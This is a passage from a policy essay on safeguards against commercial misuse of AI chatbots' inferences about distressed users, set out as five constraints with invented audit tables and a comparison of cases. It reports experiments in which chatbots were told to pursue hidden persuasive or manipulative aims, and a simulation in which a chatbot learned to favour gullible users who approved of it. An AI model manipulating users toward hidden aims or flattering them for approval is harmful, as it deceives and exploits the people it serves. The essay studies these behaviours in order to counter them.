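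Separation mainly blocks the reuse of data. It also makes a sales algorithm less likely to drift towards unhappy customers, because mood is no longer an input. But the algorithm may use a substitute for mood, such as messages sent at three in the morning. In the first section's invented shop, a good detector added 2.1 percentage points to the success rate of offers, and a crude one added 0.6. If separation left the seller with only the crude detector, it would remove about 70% of the incentive, which is worthwhile but incomplete protection.

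Marketing suppression requires the marketing team to be told to leave Anna alone, which can reveal that she is vulnerable. A company could limit what the team learns by using a gate that lets very little information through. Marketing submits a list of people it wants to contact, and the safety system returns the list with some names missing and no reasons given. The system also removes some names at random so that marketing can't treat the missing names as a list of vulnerable people. In the invented shop, it could remove all 100 flagged users and a third of the other 900. Only one missing name in four would then belong to a flagged user, and the shop would lose about six more sales.

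The random names have to stay the same for as long as the flags last. If the system drew new names every week, all 100 flagged users but only about 11 unflagged ones would be missing four weeks in a row, and marketing could easily tell who was flagged.

The evidence for separation comes from cases rather than experiments. The BetterHelp case is the most instructive, because an advertising platform needed only an email address from the company to infer that someone had probably looked for therapy.

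### Transparency at three levels

A service can tell users that monitoring exists, when it acts and what it has inferred. For Anna, that could mean a notice when she signs up, a line beside a reply saying the system changed it because she seemed distressed, and a page listing each estimate with a button to dispute it. These measures address hidden help. They do not prevent a company from reusing data, but they give users a better chance of noticing the reuse.

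Companies may worry that an intervention will stop working once people know about it. The best evidence on this comes from research on nudges. *Comparing transparent and covert nudges* (Bruns, Fillon and colleagues, 2025) pooled 23 publications that compared nudges with and without a message disclosing them. The disclosed nudges worked slightly better (effect size 0.12). This advantage disappeared under some corrections for publication bias and grew under another. It also disappeared when the comparison was limited to studies that included a group without any nudge. The safest conclusion is that disclosure did not weaken the nudges. But 88% of the results concerned defaults, such as pre-ticked boxes, and only two of the experiments took place outside a laboratory or online survey.

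Disclosure may also have done so little simply because many participants never took it in, as Michaelsen (2024) points out in *Transparency and nudging*. In several studies, only about half or fewer could answer a simple multiple-choice question about the nudge or the message. The stakes were usually low, and the researchers often benefited from the choice they encouraged, for instance when the default was to answer extra questions without pay. Participants who depended on those researchers for payment may have read the disclosure as a request.

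Disclosure did weaken a few nudges. In one experiment, it cut the share of people who gave part of a 50-cent bonus to charity from 62% to 50%. In another, where people furnished an imaginary flat, it made them less likely to accept preselected luxury features, but not preselected environmentally friendly ones. It also weakened a nudge towards a risky lottery. Michaelsen suggests that the result depends on whether the nudge fits the person's own values. If so, disclosure would leave most welcome help intact while weakening sales pitches that people would rather refuse.

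Two recent experiments with chatbots tested how well disclosure counters stronger influence. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026), 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot that argued for a policy and was told to hide this aim. The table shows how much their support for the policy rose on a 100-point scale.

| What people saw | Rise in support |
|---|---|
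| No notice | 12.6 points |
| A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated | 13.1 points |
| The label, plus the chatbot's aim and its actual instructions | 6.3 points |

Labeling the chatbot as an AI made no real difference to its influence, probably because at least 98% of people in every group already knew they were talking to an AI. Telling them what the chatbot was trying to do halved its influence. A general notice that "we may monitor conversations for your safety" could be as weak as the label, because it leaves out what the service will do.

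The experiment also gives some reason to think that disclosure filters out welcome influence along with the unwelcome kind. The chatbot was instructed to persuade with facts and evidence, so the disclosure may have made people discount some good arguments. People who initially supported the policy less were angrier and argued back more, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found no sign that the disclosure changed this pattern.

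The other experiment tested warnings during the conversation. Smith, Eslami and colleagues (2026), in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster*, asked 488 Americans to seek advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden aim, such as steering people who asked about money towards risky investments. About half used an interface called DISARM. After the chatbot's third reply, this interface displayed a warning that the chatbot could be manipulative. From then on, a small tag under a reply showed whether the chatbot had used emotional, cognitive or social pressure. Clicking on the reply highlighted the phrase that applied the pressure, explained the tactic and described the hidden aim it might serve.

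On a scale of 0 to 100, people without DISARM moved 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, while people with DISARM moved 3.3 points, or 78% less. They moved less even though they went along with the conversation in about 40% of their messages and challenged the chatbot's motives in fewer than 5%.

In DISARM, the chatbot wrote down its tactic and aim before each reply, and the interface displayed this plan, which an outsider would not have. When Smith and colleagues tried to detect tactics from the text alone, their classifier barely agreed with two human annotators. On a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement, it scored between 0.01 and 0.11, while the annotators scored only 0.35 to 0.49 with each other. So Anna could not yet rely on a browser add-on to warn her about a manipulative chatbot.

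The operator of a monitoring system has a plan to disclose, because its own software records a flag and selects an action before the user sees anything. But there is no written plan to disclose when a chatbot has learned to encourage gullible users because they approve of it, as in Williams and colleagues' simulation. An operator could also disclose a false or incomplete plan, which is why Rauchfleisch and Jungherr want disclosures to be binding and auditable.

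### A dashboard of the user

Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, built something close to the most detailed level of transparency, a display of what a chatbot has inferred about its user. They worked with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose internal calculations researchers can inspect. As the model processes a conversation, each of its layers produces a list of 5,120 numbers. The researchers added a sentence such as "I think the age of this user is" and trained a simple classifier, called a linear probe, on the numbers at the end of it:

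probability = σ(x · θ)

Here x is the list of numbers, θ is a list of weights the probe learns, and σ converts the result into a probability. The training data were conversations in which language models played users of a known age, gender, education or social class.

The researchers could also change how the model represented the user by adding a suitable vector to its internal activations. When someone asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot at first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's social class to low, it said there were no direct flights.

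Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried a dashboard that showed the model's guesses about the four traits and let users correct them. After six turns of conversation, the guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average, though less often for women than for men. One man kept getting suggestions for dresses, and the dashboard showed him that the model had classified him as a woman. The same kind of explanation could help a person who gets oddly guarded answers because of a mistaken safety flag.

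The dashboard did not show moods, and adding them would be difficult. Researchers would need conversations from people whose moods they knew, but they cannot measure moods directly. *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States* (2026) argues for testing whether such inferences are valid and reliable. Without those tests, a bar reading "distressed: 80%" would look more certain than it is. It could also upset someone who was already low. Even with demographic traits, five of the 19 participants were uncomfortable seeing what the chatbot had inferred, although participants generally wanted the display. Anna might prefer a page she can open when she chooses, rather than a bar that is always on the screen.

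The dashboard's probe creates a problem because it detects users' traits. To show Anna that the model treats her as lonely, a company has to extract that inference in a form that its ad software could also read. Three participants worried that companies would use their inferred traits for targeted advertising. This kind of transparency therefore depends on keeping the probe's results separate from the ad software, and the safest design would send the results to Anna's screen without storing them.

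### Consent while the user is well

A service can ask users in advance what it may do if they seem to be in danger. It needs to ask separately about each kind of intervention, record the wording each person accepted, and occasionally remind them that they can change their mind. ChatGPT's Trusted Contact follows roughly this pattern. Advance consent turns hidden or unwelcome help into help that the person has requested. Designers have to choose when to ask, because the Court of Appeal held in the Sky Betting case that a person's vulnerability is irrelevant to whether they have consented.

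But many people at risk will never opt in. Organ donation gives some idea of how much defaults matter. Countries where people have to sign up as donors have far fewer donors than countries that assume consent, according to *An Audit Framework for Adopting AI-Nudging on Children* (2023). The invented figures below apply three kinds of setting to the 1,500 people at risk in the earlier example of a million users.

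| Setting for alerts to a relative | Share of people at risk who have alerts on | People covered |
|---|---|---|
| Off unless the user turns it on | 5% | 75 |
| Every user must answer yes or no at sign-up | 40% | 600 |
| On unless the user turns it off | 80% | 1,200 |

Turning alerts on by default covers the most people, but many of them will never have considered whether they want alerts. *Nudging Consent and the New Opt Out System* (2024), on health data in England, counts defaults among the most powerful nudges, so leaving one unchanged is poor evidence that a user wants a company to call a relative. Requiring users to choose at sign-up is a better compromise because it reaches people who would never look through the settings and still gets a decision from each of them.

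How much consent a service needs should also depend on the intervention. It doesn't need permission to show a helpline, which anyone can ignore, and it could turn on slightly more careful answers by default as long as it says so. Disclosure is unlikely to make people reject such a default. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) found that telling people about a digital default in advance made them more likely to keep it. Alerting a relative or secretly keeping someone talking should require explicit consent. Under this rule, the 1,425 people in the first row who never turn on alerts would still get help that is offered openly.

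Offering help openly will not be enough for some users. ChatGPT recommended a crisis line to Sophie Rottenberg, but her family learned of her conversations with it only after her death. If chatbots never alert anyone without the user's consent, some people like her will die whom an unwanted alert might have saved. The argument for this rule is that compulsory alerts could also lead people to stop confiding in the chatbot, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

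People may also withdraw consent when they most need the alerts. A service could let them choose in advance whether turning off the alerts takes effect immediately or after a day.

### Limits on intervention

The just-in-time adaptive interventions in the first section, based on Nahum-Shani and colleagues' framework, use the same loop with users' consent. *A Comparison of Methods for Testing and Implementing Community Health Interventions* explains that their designers have to settle which actions a program can take at each decision point. A program that can only send a breathing exercise or do nothing therefore cannot offer a discount.

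*A Social Support Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Individuals With Depressive Symptoms* (Elmer, Wolf and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 25 people waiting for psychotherapy answered short questionnaires on their phones for 18 days. They completed 2,689 questionnaires, about six each per day. When their answers met certain conditions, a program encouraged them to seek support from people they knew. It did this 377 times, slightly less than once a day per person. This is close to what a chatbot might do for Anna, except that the participants had joined a study and supplied the information knowingly.

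The framework alone does not make a program benign. *Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions to Promote Behavioral Health* describes how such programs can "capitalize on states of vulnerability and opportunity", a phrase a marketing department could also use about customers. A state of opportunity is a time when a person is open to positive change, such as when someone with social anxiety is in a public place and could practise approaching people.

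A commercial service could also adopt a closed list of permitted acts. Its software might show a helpline, suggest calling a friend, answer more carefully or ask a human reviewer to consider an alert. It would have no command for sending an offer, changing a price or using a notification to bring the person back. Human reviewers would have to approve any act involving someone else, and the company should not judge them by the number of alerts they send. The algorithm that chooses among the permitted acts would never receive figures on time spent, messages opened or purchases. This prevents the company from changing the algorithm's objective to increasing use or sales, a change that a rule about data sharing would miss.

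Choosing messages by how often people open them can favor the less helpful one. Suppose 40% of people open a dramatic message and 10% of those feel better afterwards, while 20% open a plainer message and 30% of those feel better. The dramatic message helps four people in 100 and the plainer one helps six, yet an algorithm that counts opens would select the dramatic one. Engineers might object that they cannot improve a message without knowing whether anyone opens it, but the company could instead randomly assign the messages, ask people the next day how they are feeling, and compare the answers. This takes longer, but it measures whether the messages make people feel better.

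A closed list is harder to enforce in a chatbot because every reply is new text. An instruction to "give a more careful answer" could cover anything from leaving out a lethal dose to talking Anna out of resigning. The company can limit this by letting a flag select only from a few published sets of instructions. An auditor could then run the same conversation with and without the flag and compare the replies. This would not catch every subtle difference, but it would reveal a systematic attempt to change someone's plans.

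The benefits of the clinical programs are also uncertain. *Effective trialing of digital interventions in daily life* discusses promising pilot studies followed by randomized trials that found no effect. *Personalized interventions for behaviour change* reviewed 62 programs and found that 71% of the studies aimed to test whether the programs were feasible, acceptable or usable. If programs built by health researchers for willing participants often fail to show a benefit, a company should not assume that its hidden intervention works well enough to justify the secrecy.

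### An audit that follows the offers

An outside auditor needs access to records of flags, interventions and commercial contact, and permission to publish the results. The audit can reveal whether the other constraints are working, but it does not block misuse by itself.

Checking conversations for manipulative tactics would be a poor way to measure how far users' beliefs have moved, since Shen and colleagues found that such tactics did not predict the size of the change. When they asked language models to predict it directly, the predictions correlated with the real changes at only about 0.3 to 0.5, where 1 would be a perfect correlation, and some models consistently predicted too much or too little change.

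For commercial misuse, an auditor can count offers instead. The test takes a sample of flagged users and pairs each one with an unflagged user of similar age, country, subscription and past activity. It then counts the advertisements, discounts and upgrade prompts that both received in the week before the flag and the week after. These invented results are for a service that has promised not to use flags for marketing:

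| | Flagged users | Similar unflagged users |
|---|---|---|
| Number of users | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Offers in the week before | 4,200 (2.1 each) | 4,000 (2.0 each) |
| Offers in the week after | 5,200 (2.6 each) | 4,000 (2.0 each) |
| Hours of use in the week before | 21,000 | 20,000 |
| Hours of use in the week after | 26,000 | 20,000 |

extra offers per flagged user = (2.6 − 2.1) − (2.0 − 2.0) = 0.5

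The flagged users received 1,000 more offers than expected. If the weekly number of offers typically varies by about two between users, chance would usually move the average by only about 0.09 offers per user, so luck is very unlikely to explain the excess. A difference near zero would be consistent with the company's promise. If the company had promised to suppress marketing to flagged users, even a difference of zero would be a failure, because those users should have received fewer offers than before.

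In this example, the company could correctly reply that flagged users received more offers because they spent more time on the service, since both groups received one offer for every five hours of use in both weeks. But the offer rate doesn't show why flagged users stayed longer. People in distress may stay online longer without encouragement, or the company may be using its estimates to keep them there.

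To find out, the auditor could create test accounts that send identical messages, then set the flag by hand on a random half of them. If the flagged accounts received more offers or more notifications urging them to return, the flag would be the cause. If they did not, the ad software might still be using its own estimate of distress from the messages. The paired-account test proposed earlier for ChatGPT's advertisements could be used to check for that.

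The comparison of real users can miss manipulation in several ways. An average can hide a large effect on a small group. If only 12% of the flags are correct, as in the earlier example, 240 of the 2,000 flagged users are at risk, and all 1,000 extra offers could have gone to them, at about four each. The test also misses changes in what people are offered, so the auditor should record prices and products as well as the number of offers. It cannot detect exploitation of a state that the company never flags, such as loneliness, or an attempt to steer someone through the wording of ordinary answers.

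The most serious gap is that the test relies on the company's own flags. Sky Betting never rated RTM risky enough to stop its marketing, so the test would have counted him as unflagged. A company could easily pass by flagging almost nobody. The auditor should therefore repeat the comparison with a much lower threshold, or ask a sample of customers to complete an independent questionnaire and use those results instead of the company's flags.

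This test needs only totals, which helps answer companies' fair objection that an audit exposes some of the most sensitive information they hold. The auditor could write the program and the company could run it on its own computers under supervision, so nobody outside would have to read Anna's messages. The auditor should choose which weeks to check after they have passed, using stored records, so that the company cannot prepare for them. The company would then have to keep a restricted record of past flags for long enough to audit, which conflicts with deleting them quickly. A copy that only the audit program can open, with a fixed deletion date, would be a reasonable compromise.

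### The earlier cases against the five constraints

In the table, "silent" means that the company statements, court documents and press reports discussed earlier do not settle the point. A company may have a safeguard it has not described. Trusted Contact does best, mainly because it asks people beforehand and warns them before it acts. The outside audit column is the emptiest, so most entries under separation depend on the companies' own descriptions or on what lawsuits and leaks happened to reveal.

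| Case | Separation of purposes | Transparency | Consent in advance | Limits on intervention | Outside audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's suicide detection in the US | Silent on who could open the scores | Partly: Facebook announced the system and showed helplines openly | No: users could not opt out | Partly: set steps, with human review before police visits | Silent; Facebook withheld its accuracy rate |
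| Sky Betting, 2017–18 | No: marketing models used customers' gambling records | No: RTM did not know about the tailoring | Disputed: part of the case is before the Supreme Court | Weak: marketing stopped only at triggers RTM could not reach | Silent |
| ChatGPT's rerouting | Silent | Partly: a general announcement, but no notice at the time | No | Weak: it also reacted to friendly messages in one user's test | Silent |
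| ChatGPT's safety summaries | Partly: OpenAI promises to use them only for serious safety concerns | Partly: a general announcement, but no described way to read them | No | Partly: limited subjects, but no described human check | Silent |
| ChatGPT's Trusted Contact | Silent | Yes: a warning comes before any review | Yes | Yes: one kind of alert, after human review | Silent |
| Crisis Text Line and Loris | No: Loris had access to conversations without names | Weak: a link to 50 paragraphs of terms | No: the link arrived during the crisis | Silent on how Loris could use what it learned | Silent |
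| BetterHelp, as charged by the FTC | No: customers' data went to advertising platforms | No: the company promised privacy | No | No | Silent; the FTC acted after the sharing had stopped |
| Meta AI conversations and advertising | Partly: Meta excludes health from ads, but its promise does not cover posts | Partly: Meta announced the practice | No: users cannot opt out | Silent on withholding ads during distress | Silent |
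| ChatGPT advertising | Silent on whether distressing chats can influence later ads | Partly: labelled ads and a list of topics that influence them | Partly: users can turn off personalisation | Partly: no ads beside signs of distress | No auditor named; one academic test of who gets ads |
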